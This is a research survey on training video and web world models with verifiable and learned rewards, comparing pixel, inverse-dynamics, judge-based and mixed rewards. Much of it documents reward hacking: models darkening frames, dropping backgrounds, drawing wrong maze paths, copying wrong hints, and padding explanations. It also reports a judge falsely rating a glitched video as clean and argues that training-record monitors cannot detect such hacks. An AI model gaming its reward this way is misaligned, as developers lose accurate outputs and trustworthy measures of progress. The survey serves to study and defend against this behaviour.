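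The amount of new scenery is a better explanation. In the robot videos, the camera and table stay still, so earlier frames and motor commands determine most of the next frame. In Minecraft, the whole view changes when the player turns, so a pixel reward mostly measures whether the generated landscape happens to match the recorded one. The original MineWorld's PSNR implies a squared error more than four times that of the original robot model, although MineWorld's videos were also twice as long.

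The robot model's frozen videos probably mattered too, because they were an obvious fault that training with the pixel reward could correct. MineWorld did not have this problem, as it already scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of motion.

Ye and colleagues also point out that a pixel reward weights every part of the frame equally, while an inverse dynamics model depends on the parts that reveal the action. They found that their models learned to darken the picture when trained with the pixel reward. On NFD, a separate measure of image quality fell from 0.692 to 0.645.

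### A judge that approved wrong paths

General vision-language models can also serve as judges without training on human preferences. In the Wan-R1 maze experiments, Liu and colleagues asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each generated video solved its maze, and used the answer as the reward.

Training on the judge's scores lowered the model's share of exact solutions on regular mazes from 33.3% to 11.1%, while training on the path checks raised it to 61.1%. The judge's scores also lowered the share of videos in which the ball reached the goal at all, from 76.4% to 55.6%. Liu and colleagues found that the model had learned to show the ball moving smoothly along wrong paths. In one example, the video contained visible glitches, but the judge wrote that there were none and gave it a perfect score.

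They conclude that learned judges are unreliable for this kind of task, but they tested only one small judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with one prompt. Other evidence suggests that this judge was a poor choice. In tests by Wu, Li and colleagues, it agreed with people on which of two robot videos was better only 58.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Training a model on such a judge mostly reinforces the judge's errors.

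Wang and colleagues had more success using models to judge their physics animations. They gave the judges four to twelve specific statements about each scene, such as that a particle moves in a spiral, and rewarded an animation only if every statement was judged true. Three vision-language models voted during training, and a fourth evaluated the results. A 7-billion-parameter language model passed 4.4% of the time after supervised training and 11.1% after reinforcement learning.

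The researchers also compared the evaluator's verdicts with human ones. Agreement was 88.2% before reinforcement learning and 88.7% after it, which they take as evidence against reward hacking. But the evaluator accepted only 11.1% of the final animations. If people accepted about the same share, a judge that rejected everything would also agree with them about 89% of the time. The share of evaluator-accepted animations that people also accepted would be more useful. The experiment also differs from world-model training because the language model wrote code and a program drew the animation.

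### The case against low-level checks

Wu, Li and colleagues argue that pixel difference, LPIPS and similar metrics miss what matters most in a robot video, such as whether the gripper actually closes on the cup. They therefore built a judge that awards up to ten points:

| Quality | Points |
|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 3 |
| Completes the task | 2 |
| Obeys basic physics | 2 |
| Outcome fits the robot's actions | 1 |
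| Stays consistent over time | 1 |
| Shows realistic contact | 1 |

The judge is a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 videos with instructions, drawn from four robot datasets. It takes eight frames from each video as input. Half of the training videos came from video generators, and people scored these. Another 3,550 were real recordings that a program had damaged, for example by shuffling frames or cutting off the end, with a fixed deduction for each kind of damage. The remaining 1,450 were undamaged recordings.

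Fine-tuning increased the share of video pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as people from 62.4% to 87.6%, measured on 50 test videos with human scores. GPT-4.1 reached 73.8%. The fine-tuned judge takes about 2.8 seconds per video, which is slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers trained a network with 98 million parameters to imitate it. This smaller network scores about 50 videos per second and supplies the reward for GRPO.

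#### Results in robot video

The world model trained on the judge's scores received 8.52 points from that judge, while the best version trained on a single low-level metric, LPIPS, received about 6.4. This higher score is weak evidence because the model was trained on the same judge's scores, but the learned reward also gave the best pixel error and LPIPS on both test datasets. As in the Minecraft comparison, the researchers' own reward beat the low-level reward even on low-level metrics. Either the new rewards provide better guidance, or the comparison runs were poorly tuned.

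Wu, Li and colleagues also ran a small blind study with human raters, which provides more independent support.

| Rival model | Judge's score for the rival | People preferred RoboAlign-R1 | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVideoGPT | 7.74 | 66.7% | 10.0% |
| RLVR-World | 6.54 | 59.3% | 14.0% |
| Wan2.2, fine-tuned | 6.01 | 62.0% | 12.7% |

People preferred the new model to all three rivals. The judge ranked iVideoGPT, an earlier token model, closest to the new model, but people preferred the new model over iVideoGPT by the widest margin. RLVR-World, trained on the low-level metrics that the paper criticises, came closest in the human study. The differences between the rivals in that study could be due to chance, but they don't support the judge's ranking.

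#### Rewarding success instead of accuracy

A more serious problem is that the scoring system can favour incorrect videos when it trains a world model, because the judge receives the instruction and the video but not the motor commands. Suppose the instruction is to pick up a cup, and the commands move the gripper five centimetres to its left. A correct world model should show the gripper missing the cup. The judge would give that video no points for completing the task, and would give more points to a video in which the gripper picks up the cup.

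Half of the ten points depend on following the instruction or completing the task, which favors videos that show success. This bias may not appear with recordings of successful demonstrations, because an accurate video of those usually shows success too. It would matter when a developer uses the world model to test a robot policy that often fails. Comparing the video with a recording avoids this bias, because the recording shows failures as well as successes. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their model improves robot control.

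### A judge that sees the action

*WorldReward* avoids this problem by giving its judge the commanded actions. The judge compares two videos generated from the same starting image and camera commands. It works on short segments of up to four actions, because a brief turn is easy to miss in a long video. For each segment, it looks at six images: the starting image, a grid of frames from both videos, and a close comparison for each action. It decides which video follows the actions better and which looks better. A vote across segments decides the result for the whole video.

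The judge's training labels came mostly from other AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 100,000 segments, and an agent based on GPT-5.5 checked its work and changed 42.1% of the answers or explanations. People reviewed a selection of these changes and confirmed 87% of them. The agent's corrections improved the judge more than the human review did. The judge agreed with people 68.7% of the time on average when trained on the original Gemini labels, 75.9% with the corrected labels, and 77.3% after human review.

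The researchers measured agreement on 760 new pairs of videos. For each pair, three people chose the better video or called it a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Judge | Action | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | 77.6% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 79.9% | 69.5% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 70.5% | – | – |
| HPSv3 | – | 73.7% | – |
| VideoAlign | – | 61.3% | 40.1% |

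VideoAlign's motion scores matched human judgments only slightly more often than guessing would. This casts further doubt on its use in the Minecraft comparison, where motion made up half of its reward. The ties may be part of the problem, since a model that scores each video separately will rarely give two the same score.

Depth Anything 3, a general 3D model that recovers the camera's path, represents the verifiable approach. It did fairly well overall, but agreed with people only 39.3% of the time on paintings and other artistic images. WorldReward reached 73.8% on the same images, although there were only about 60 pairs. Checking the camera's path evidently depends on having images from which a 3D model can estimate depth.

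#### Training on the judge's preferences

The researchers then used the judge to train WorldPlay, keeping everything else the same as in the WorldCompass experiment. The judge compares every pair of clips in each group of candidates. A clip's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. In a group of four, a clip with two wins and a tie gets a reward of 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83.

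Over 381 frames, accuracy was 56.4% on combined actions, compared with 54.8% for WorldCompass, and 78.8% on simple actions, compared with 76.6%. The HPSv3 picture-quality score also improved. If anything, these tests favoured WorldCompass, because its reward combined a camera check with HPSv3.

In a blind study of 200 video pairs, each judged by three raters, people preferred the new model's visual quality in 48.9% of judgements and WorldCompass's in 25.2%. For action following, the figures were 39.8% and 34.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The learned judge's clearest advantage over the mixed reward is therefore in visual quality, and any benefit for action following is small.

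### Mixing the two

WorldCompass and WorldCycle combine checks with preferences by adding an HPSv3 score to the rewards described in the previous section. The check keeps the camera on its intended path, and the preference score discourages blurred or distorted frames. In WorldCompass, combining the two also improved action following compared with the camera check alone. Movement is easier to recognise in a clear picture, so better image quality can also raise the action reward.

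*WorldReward* found a similar benefit when both signals came from its learned judge.

| Reward | Accuracy on combined actions | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | −0.33 |
| Action preference only | 52.7% | 0.21 |
| Visual preference only | 27.8% | 0.89 |
| Both | 56.4% | 1.02 |

To combine signals with different scales, the program first standardises each one within the group of candidates. It then computes a training weight

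$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\lambda A_{\text{action}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{visual}}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $A_{\text{action}}$ and $A_{\text{visual}}$ are the standardised scores, $\lambda$ sets their relative importance and $Z$ controls the scale. As in DiffusionNFT, a weight above 0.5 moves the model towards a clip, and a weight below 0.5 moves it away.

Suppose a clip follows its command one standard deviation better than average but looks one standard deviation worse. If both signals count equally, they cancel out and the clip has no effect. If the action signal gets two-thirds of the weight and $Z = 1$, the clip's weight is 0.67, so the model learns to produce more such clips. A verifier can't determine how much picture quality to give up for better control, so the developer has to decide.

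A mixed reward also keeps the weaknesses of its parts. HPSv3 scores each frame separately, so it can miss colours that change gradually over a long video. *WorldReward* reports such colour shifts, along with a loss of texture, in videos from WorldCompass. Colours stayed more stable with its own judge, which compares several frames at once and includes the starting image.

Another option is to check the videos separately from the reward and use the results only to decide when to stop training, as EVA did. Because the checks never enter the reward, the model can't learn to exploit them, but choosing a stopping point still depends on the checks being right.

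### Cost, coverage and checking the checker

| | Comparison with a recording | Recovered action | General preference model | Specialised judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs in advance | A recording of each outcome | An inverse dynamics or 3D model | Many human comparisons | Scored or compared videos from world models |
| Can assess | Recorded outcomes | Visible effects of an action | The look of any video | Action, task and appearance |
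| Typical mistake | Penalises a valid alternative | Overlooks events the player didn't cause | Accepts an attractive video of the wrong action | Accepts a convincing error |
| Way to inspect a score | Compare the frames | Compare two lists of actions | Collect new human ratings | Read its explanation and collect new ratings |

The effort required to build a preference reward depends on where the labels come from. VideoAlign needed 180,000 annotations. Wu, Li and colleagues used 10,000 scored videos, many of which a program had scored, and fine-tuned their judge in about half an hour on eight GPUs. Verifiable rewards can also require a lot of work that is easy to overlook. RLIR needs no new labels in Minecraft only because the VPT project had already trained an inverse dynamics model.

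During reinforcement learning, the time needed to score each video matters more. Comparing pixels takes almost no time. Pairwise judging is much slower because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size. A group of 16 clips contains 120 pairs, and the 9-billion-parameter judge in *WorldReward* must process six images and generate written reasoning for each pair.

Verifiable rewards are easiest to audit when they break down into simple facts. If RLIR gives a video a low score, a developer can find the frame where the inverse dynamics model output "back" instead of "forward" and look at it. A preference model that outputs a single number gives the developer no such detail to check. Judges that write explanations are not necessarily easier to audit, because the explanation can be as wrong as the score. In the Wan-R1 experiment, the judge described a video as clean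 with smooth movement, and only someone who watched the video could tell that the description was false.

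## How do models exploit verifiable rewards?

A verifier checks only some properties of a prediction. Training favours any change that raises the reward, including changes that make the unchecked properties worse. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the developer wanted it to measure, or while making it worse. The previous section showed that preference models and vision-language judges are vulnerable to reward hacking, and fixed checks are too.

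### Dark frames and empty backgrounds

In the clearest case from a world model, mentioned in the previous section, training with the pixel reward made the model's Minecraft videos darker. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Some of the footage was dark, so the model could raise its average reward by darkening every frame, without showing the player's movements any better. They report no test of this explanation, such as training only on bright footage.

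A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the player turns, and the newly visible area has a brightness of 0.1 in 60% of recordings and 0.7 in the other 40%. A model that reproduces this mix has an average pixel error of 0.288, because its guess often differs from the recording. A model that always shows the dark version has an average error of 0.24. As with the drawer that always opens, a model gets a higher reward by always producing the more common outcome, which here is a dark image. Someone who watched only the reward would have seen progress while image quality fell.

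Image generators show a similar problem. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with several rewards, including the GenEval object checks. Models trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but often simplified or dropped the background and repeated structures that scored well. Models trained on human-preference scores settled into recurring styles and colours. Liang and colleagues say the hacking of verifiable rewards is typically more severe and can appear very early in training. They support the comparison with example images, so the size of the difference is unclear.

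How much of the output a check covers may matter more than whether the check is a program or a trained judge. GenEval gives no credit for anything around the requested objects, so the model can leave it out without lowering its score. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the maze experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which a vision-language judge misdirected training but a programmed check did not. That programmed check covered most of the picture, including the background.

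Liang and colleagues also found that a KL penalty mostly delayed the faults in generated images. The reward rose more slowly with the penalty, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without it had similar faults. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, by contrast, the penalty prevented most of the loss in image quality at the same GenEval score.

The formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty suggests why results might differ. If an image with a rich background and one with a plain background earn the same reward, the penalty keeps them in their original proportions. But an object detector may work better on plain backgrounds. Suppose it recognises the giraffes in 95% of plain images and 85% of rich ones. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the ideal model's ratio of plain to rich images would be about seven times the ratio before training. Neither group of researchers tested this.

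In each of these cases, the model exploited a gap between what the program checks and what the developer wants. The table adds two examples from earlier sections (the vanishing objects in Le and colleagues' work and the maze with every corridor coloured in) and two shortcuts that seem possible but have not appeared in the experiments.

| What the program checks | What the developer wants | Shortcut | Evidence |
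|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels are close to the recording | A believable view that follows the player's actions | Darken every frame | Observed |
| The requested objects are present | A complete picture | Drop the background | Observed |
| Acceleration is constant | A realistic fall | Make the object vanish | Observed |
| A path connects start and goal without touching walls | One route through the maze | Colour every corridor | Observed |
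| The view returns to where it started | A world that stays the same | Freeze the scene, or hardly move | Inferred |
| A second model recovers the action | Movement that people would recognise | Add cues that only the second model reads | Inferred |

### Shortcuts in round trips and recovered actions

A frozen video gets a perfect score for returning to its starting view, so *WorldCycle* also rewards action following and picture quality. Returning adds at most 1.5 points to the total reward, and following the actions adds at most 2. A frozen video therefore gets 1.5 points and little else, while a video that follows every action but gets only 60% of the points for returning scores 2.9 before picture quality is counted.

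A model could improve both its action score and its reward for returning by moving the camera less than the user expects. The action score comes from WorldCompass and mostly ignores distance, so a short step forward can count as much as a long one. Shorter steps also allow less drift, which raises the reward for returning. CycleBench doesn't measure how far the camera travels, so its results can't rule this out.

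The reward for recovering actions could be exploited in a different way, through small visual details. Ye and colleagues present the reward's sensitivity to small visual faults, such as missing cracks in a tree trunk, as a strength. But if one detail can make the inverse dynamics model's correct answer wrong, another might make a wrong answer correct. The world model could then learn to draw that detail instead of the movement, or to exaggerate whatever the inverse dynamics model relies on.

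Their results show no sign of this. The best trained model's recovered-action score stayed below that of real gameplay, and the separate measures of video quality mostly improved. Ye and colleagues also say their reward is largely unaffected by overall brightness, which removes the incentive to darken frames. For the same reason, the reward wouldn't correct a model whose frames were already too dark.

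### When hacks and correct answers earn the same reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, developed a theory of how such errors spread during training. They consider a verifier that either accepts or rejects each output. It accepts every correct output but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. If $p_G$ is the probability that the model produces a correct output and $p_H$ the probability that it produces a hack, then

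$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p},$$

where $p$ is the acceptance rate and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The average reward equals $p$. It stays the same if the model swaps correct outputs for hacks.

A model can improve even as hacks make up a larger share of its accepted outputs. Suppose the share of outputs the verifier accepts rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of those that are hacks rises from 20% to 30%. Correct outputs then increase from 40% to 56% of the total. If acceptance then reaches 90% and the hacked share 60%, correct outputs fall to 36%, so the model has got worse even though its reward has kept rising.

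Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which the hacked share grows:

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

Here $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected outputs. Each gives the direction of parameter change that makes its group more probable fastest. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. For example, a model might learn to draw the requested objects more clearly by removing the background. The second term is never negative and grows with the hacked share, because hacks that the model already produces earn rewards and contribute to the update.

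In the simplest model, with one parameter per group, the first term equals −1 and the second equals $2q$, so the hacked share grows when hacks make up more than half of the accepted outputs. In a neural network, the groups share parameters, so the threshold can be above or below one half and can change during training.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial tasks in which a model chooses from a fixed list of responses. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. The reward rose in all three cases.

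### Why training records can't reveal hacks

Suppose a verifier accepts two videos, A and B, but one is correct and the other is a hack. Because the verifier accepts both, the model receives the same updates whether A or B is the correct one, and the training record of outputs, rewards, probabilities and gradients is identical. A monitoring program that sees only this record must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

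Moya and colleagues prove from this that no such program is guaranteed to detect hacks or to identify which accepted outputs are hacks. They also prove that no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct outputs. This applies to penalties that limit how the model changes, because they don't use any information about which accepted outputs are correct.

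Hacks can still be visible to people despite the proof. Anyone who watches a darkened Minecraft video can see the problem, because they have knowledge of Minecraft that the reward doesn't contain.

### A language model that learned to copy

Moya and colleagues tested whether the theory holds in ordinary training by giving a small language model a puzzle. The model receives six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits, so the correct answer has 12 digits. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also includes a hint whose last two digits are correct but whose first ten contain a mistake, so a model that copies the hint gets the full reward for a wrong answer.

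The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with no KL penalty and only 320 sampled answers in total. The table shows averages over five runs on new puzzles.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks among accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

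All five runs moved in the same direction, as did five more that started from a different mixture. But the researchers had taught the model to copy hints beforehand, and copies already outnumbered correct answers. The experiment shows how quickly reinforcement learning can amplify a hack, but provides little evidence of how often a model will discover one by itself.

### Do the results apply to graded rewards?

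Most video rewards are graded rather than pass/fail, which can make hacking worse than in the theory. In the theory, a hack and a correct output earn the same reward, and the model's existing tendencies determine which becomes more common. A graded reward can score the hack higher. For example, a video with the ball missing can satisfy the constant-acceleration formula better than one where the ball falls correctly.

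Video rewards also violate the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct output, because a pixel reward penalises convincing scenery that differs from the recording. Correct predictions can then become rarer even without hacking, so the exact condition for growth doesn't apply to such rewards.

The argument about training records should also apply to generated frames, because it holds whenever two outputs of different quality have the same score. One frame might have a misplaced shadow, while another is missing the cup that the robot is supposed to lift. If both have the same LPIPS score, no record of LPIPS scores will show which frame is more useful.

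The best direct evidence on graded rewards comes from language models. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, citing features of the request such as the user's role. Because the rules are a program, the researchers could compute exactly which features had determined each decision, and so measure the true quality of every explanation during training.

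One imperfect reward measured whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to satisfy this test by citing almost every feature. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when only three mattered. On new cases, the imperfect reward reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs, so the problem was the reward, not the training method.

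Some flawed rewards did not lead to hacking. When the program checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, nearly every answer earned full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the citations weakened learning. Using a language model instead of the program to read the citations did no harm. These results cover one task and one model size, but they show that a graded reward can rise while the quality it is meant to measure declines.

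### Adding a second reward

The most common defence is to add a second reward for something the first doesn't measure. When Liang and colleagues added a human-preference score to GenEval, the model kept the requested objects and drew richer scenes around them. Hacking appeared later and was less severe, but it could still dominate if training continued long enough, so they recommend stopping early.

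Adding other rewards also slows progress on the first. After the same number of training iterations, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 97.6% on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone, and 92.4% when trained on GenEval, a preference score and a text-matching score with equal weight. The lower score may be the better result if some of the extra points from training on GenEval alone came from shortcuts.

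Le and colleagues added their comparison of visual features for the same reason, after objects began to vanish. In each case, the developers had to know about a shortcut before they could choose a reward to block it. A second reward also has its own gaps. HPSv3, for example, can miss slow colour changes.

### Varying the task

*WorldCycle* varies the length of its round trips so that the model can't memorise when to turn back. Each training step randomly divides a 16-clip rollout into one, two, four or eight round trips of equal length.

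The idea is sensible, but the researchers didn't compare it with trips of a fixed length. Their ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, test only the two round-trip rewards and the order in which training introduces them. The loops in CycleBench would expose a memorised reversal, but the main results average the scores on loops with those on other sequences.

### Measuring with a different tool

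A model that exploits one measuring program's errors should score worse when another program measures it. *WorldCycle* used the point tracker CoTracker for the reward and a different matching program, RoMa, for the evaluation. Distances between views that should match still fell, so the improvement didn't depend on errors specific to CoTracker. EVA's second inverse dynamics model provided similar evidence for robot videos.

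This defence works only against faults in the measuring tool. If both tools measure the same incomplete property, both will give the same hack a high score. For example, CoTracker and RoMa would both measure a frozen scene as returning exactly to its starting view. The Minecraft model's dark frames showed up in the metrics only because Ye and colleagues also measured image quality, which their pixel reward didn't cover.

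### Withholding credit without evidence

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, built a verifier that checks for evidence before giving credit. They had trained robot video models using VideoAlign and another learned judge as rewards. Some high-scoring videos hid mistakes behind blur or shadows, while others barely moved, simplified the background, or broke the laws of physics. But the rewards had hardly risen during training, so these examples are clearer evidence that the judges overrate bad videos than that the models learned to exploit the judges.

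The new verifier combines a vision-language model with other tools. The model first describes 32 frames of the video without seeing the instruction, so that it can't mistake what should happen for what did. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of required actions and outcomes. It then compares the two, returns to doubtful frames with the help of CoTracker3 and a second tool that flags surprising motion, and grades the video. A fixed formula turns the grades into a score:

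$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P),$$

where $T$ is task completion, $P$ physical plausibility and $V$ visual quality. If the evidence shows that the task failed, or if the essential action isn't visible, a final rule called a gate sets the reward to zero.

The formula gives points for motion and picture quality, so without the gate, a failed attempt with perfect motion and a clear picture would score 0.30, and a messy failure as little as 0.05. If every video in a group failed, GRPO would then reinforce the best-looking failure. With the gate, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

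| Verifier (using Doubao 2.1 Pro) | Failed or unclear videos with a positive reward | Videos with real progress given zero |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores the video directly | 50 of 60 | 1 of 20 |
| Full system without the gate | 48 of 60 | 3 of 20 |
| Full system | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

The gate clearly accounts for the result, since the full system without it did little better than direct scoring. With a second vision-language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the gate reduced wrong positive rewards from 51 to 3. But the test counts any positive reward as an error, even 0.05, and without the gate the formula gives at least that much to any failed video the system can assess. Li and colleagues also developed the system on these videos, and the labels were generated automatically. The perfect scores therefore probably overstate how well the system would do on new videos.

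Three world models trained with this reward gained between 0.8 and 3.1 points on a benchmark of questions about robot videos. The training also used a new sampling method, and no matching run used a different reward, so the gains aren't evidence that the gate prevented hacking.

The gate could also do harm in a world model that follows motor commands. The models in this experiment received only a first image and an instruction, so a video that showed the task failing was wrong. When motor commands would make the task fail, an accurate video shows the failure, and the gate would give it zero. This is the same bias towards success that the RoboAlign-R1 judge has. For the gate to be useful in such a model, its list of requirements would have to describe what the commands should cause instead of the instructed task.

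### Testing the verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues tested their rewards before training any model on them. For 60 decisions, they wrote explanations of known quality, including padded and irrelevant ones, and counted how often each reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher. This error rate was 50.4%, no better than chance, for the reward that checked only the decision, and 20.8% for the one that encouraged padding.

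The error rate alone didn't predict hacking. A reward with heavy random noise was wrong more often, at 30.8%, but its errors weren't consistently too high or too low, whereas the padding reward consistently gave too much credit for something the model could easily do. The researchers could predict which kind of problem would appear by considering the error rate, whether the reward scored too high or too low, and how often it gave full marks in a short trial. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the padding reward always led to a lower true score than the exact reward, though the size of the gap varied unpredictably.

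World-model developers could similarly test a reward by darkening a recording, freezing it, removing an object or blanking out its background, then checking whether the damaged video scores higher than an imperfect prediction that uses none of these shortcuts. Such a test might have revealed the incentive to darken Minecraft frames before any training took place, but it would cover only the shortcuts that someone thought to include.

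### Auditing a sample

Moya and colleagues' theory implies that a guaranteed correction needs information from outside the verifier. They obtained it by checking the true correctness of some accepted answers during training. These audits provide an estimate $h$ of the direction that makes hacks more probable. Simply moving the model the opposite way could also reduce correct answers, so their method first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the estimated direction of increasing reward:

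$$v = h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

It then subtracts a multiple of $v$ from the ordinary update. To a first approximation, this leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so any fall in hacks means an equal rise in correct answers.

| Training on the digit puzzle | Average audits per run | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% |
| With every accepted answer audited | 293 | 97.2% |
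| With a quarter of accepted answers audited | 72 | 95.2% |

The information from the audits mattered more than the projection. Subtracting $h$ without the projection gave 98.4% correct answers with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits, slightly more than the full method in both cases. The projection mainly helped early on. With full audits, the model gave 85.0% correct answers after five rounds with the projection and 65.6% without it.

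A person can do 72 checks by hand, which is the method's most attractive feature for videos. But the model already used the puzzle's one dominant hack constantly, so even a small sample contained many examples of it. If a world model made a cup disappear in one video out of a thousand, 72 random audits would miss the fault about 93% of the time. The auditors would also need a clear rule for which videos count as correct. The rule is obvious for a digit puzzle, but someone would have to invent one for a slightly blurred view of an unrecorded landscape.

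## Do better scores make world models more useful?

A reward may measure something users don't need, even if no model exploits it. Developers want world models for testing robot policies, planning and training agents, and a lower LPIPS matters only if it helps with one of these. Few experiments have compared a world model's usefulness before and after reinforcement learning, but RLVR-World (Wu et al.) does so for policy testing and planning.

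### Testing robot policies

They used their video model in place of a real robot to test four policies: RT-1 from the start of training, 15% of the way through and the end, plus a related policy called RT-1-X. The tasks were to open or close a top, middle or bottom drawer. Each test started from a real image. The policy chose an action, the model generated the next frame, and this repeated for up to 112 frames. The model's reinforcement learning used videos of only seven frames, so the test also shows whether the improvement holds in much longer rollouts.

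Each policy made 90 simulated attempts at opening drawers and 90 at closing them. The table compares the policies' success rates in simulation with those on the real robot. The last row gives the average size of the difference.

| Policy | Opening, real | Before RL | After RL | Closing, real | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, start of training | 0.0% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
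| RT-1-X | 51.9% | 18.8% | 33.3% | 74.1% | 56.7% | 71.1% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 70.4% | 50.0% | 62.2% | 88.9% | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5% | 48.9% | 62.2% | 92.6% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Average error (points) | – | 22.6 | 12.4 | – | 15.3 | 8.9 |

Reinforcement learning cut the error by more than 40% on both tasks. The original model had underestimated all three policies that could do the tasks. Its frozen videos may partly explain this, since a drawer can't open once the video stops moving.

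Training slightly lowered the success rate that the model showed for the untrained policy, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to show more successes. A model that had would also have come closer to the real rates of these three policies, but it would have raised the untrained policy's rate too. The trained model still showed the untrained policy closing the drawer in 19% of attempts, while the real robot never closed it with that policy.

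Developers often only need to rank policies to decide which one to keep. Reinforcement learning made less difference to the rankings. The original model already ranked the policies correctly for closing drawers. For opening drawers, it scored the second-best policy about one point above the best. The trained model gave those two the same score, although their real success rates differ by 11 points.

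Wu and colleagues also compared their model with SIMPLER, a set of hand-built physics simulators for the same robot. The better version of SIMPLER had an average error of 17.0 points on the opening task and 17.9 on the closing task. The trained video model had a lower error on both tasks, and the original video model only on closing.

All the real success rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that each policy made 27 real attempts at each task. With so few attempts, a measured rate of 70% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the trained model's remaining error is about as large as the uncertainty in the real rates.

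A single annotator judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded, using only its last frame and the task description and without knowing which model or policy had produced the attempt. The researchers had first tried two general vision-language models for this, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' judgments changed with small changes in the prompt and were inconsistent about how far a drawer had to open to count as a success.

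The most important limit is the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues left out tasks that involve picking up objects, because the model often showed a successful grasp even when the gripper was some distance from the object. They blame the training data, which came from expert operators and contained no failed grasps. The drawer recordings included failures, such as a drawer slipping out of the gripper. The improvement in the table therefore applies to tasks whose training data included failures.

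### Planning for web agents

Wu and colleagues also tested their web-page model as part of an agent that plans before it clicks. They used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on shopping, forum, map and other websites. At each step, the agent goes through this loop:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, proposes an action 20 times, and a program keeps the three most frequent proposals.
2. The world model predicts which page elements each action would add, remove or update.
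3. DeepSeek-V3 picks the ten most important predicted changes and summarises them.
4. DeepSeek-V3 rates each summary from 1 to 5 for progress towards the goal. It does this 20 times, and a program averages the ratings.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average.

The reward for training the world model was the F1 score of its predicted changes. Suppose a click changes four elements, and the model predicts five changes, of which three are correct. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, so

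$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67.$$

The model loses reward both for inventing changes and for leaving them out.

Reinforcement learning raised F1 from 49.9% to 65.1%, but the agent's success rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%. That is about 18 more tasks out of 812, which could be due to chance. Success rose from 6.6% to 10.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code, and from 18.2% to 21.9% on the shopping site. It hardly changed on maps and fell slightly on content-management pages.

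A large gain in prediction might bring a small gain in success for at least two reasons. The world model can only influence the choice among three proposals, so it can't help when all three are wrong. Wu and colleagues also trained it only on short examples. To save memory, they discarded about half of the recorded transitions, those whose page and answer together were too long, and they expect better results from training on longer ones.

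F1 also counts every element equally. For example, a click that puts a shoe in the shopping basket might change the basket's item count and nine elements in menus and banners. A model that predicts those nine changes but misses the count has an F1 of 0.95, even though the planner can't determine from its prediction whether the click worked. Lambert and colleagues described the same objective mismatch for simpler world models, where the objective was likelihood instead of a metric like F1.

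The experiment compares only two versions of the world model. It doesn't include an agent that skips planning and takes DeepSeek-V3's most frequent proposal, so it can't show whether either version helps.

### Agents that learn to predict

The web agent uses separate models to predict outcomes and choose actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a single language model to do both. Its method, RWML, first runs the agent on tasks and records the observation that follows each action. It then uses GRPO to train the agent to reason about an action and predict the next observation.

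A separate network, called an embedding model, turns the predicted and recorded observations into two lists of numbers. The reward is 1 if the lists are similar enough and 0 otherwise, so a prediction can receive a reward of 1 even if its wording differs from the recording. As with LPIPS, the target is a recording, but the comparison relies on a trained network.

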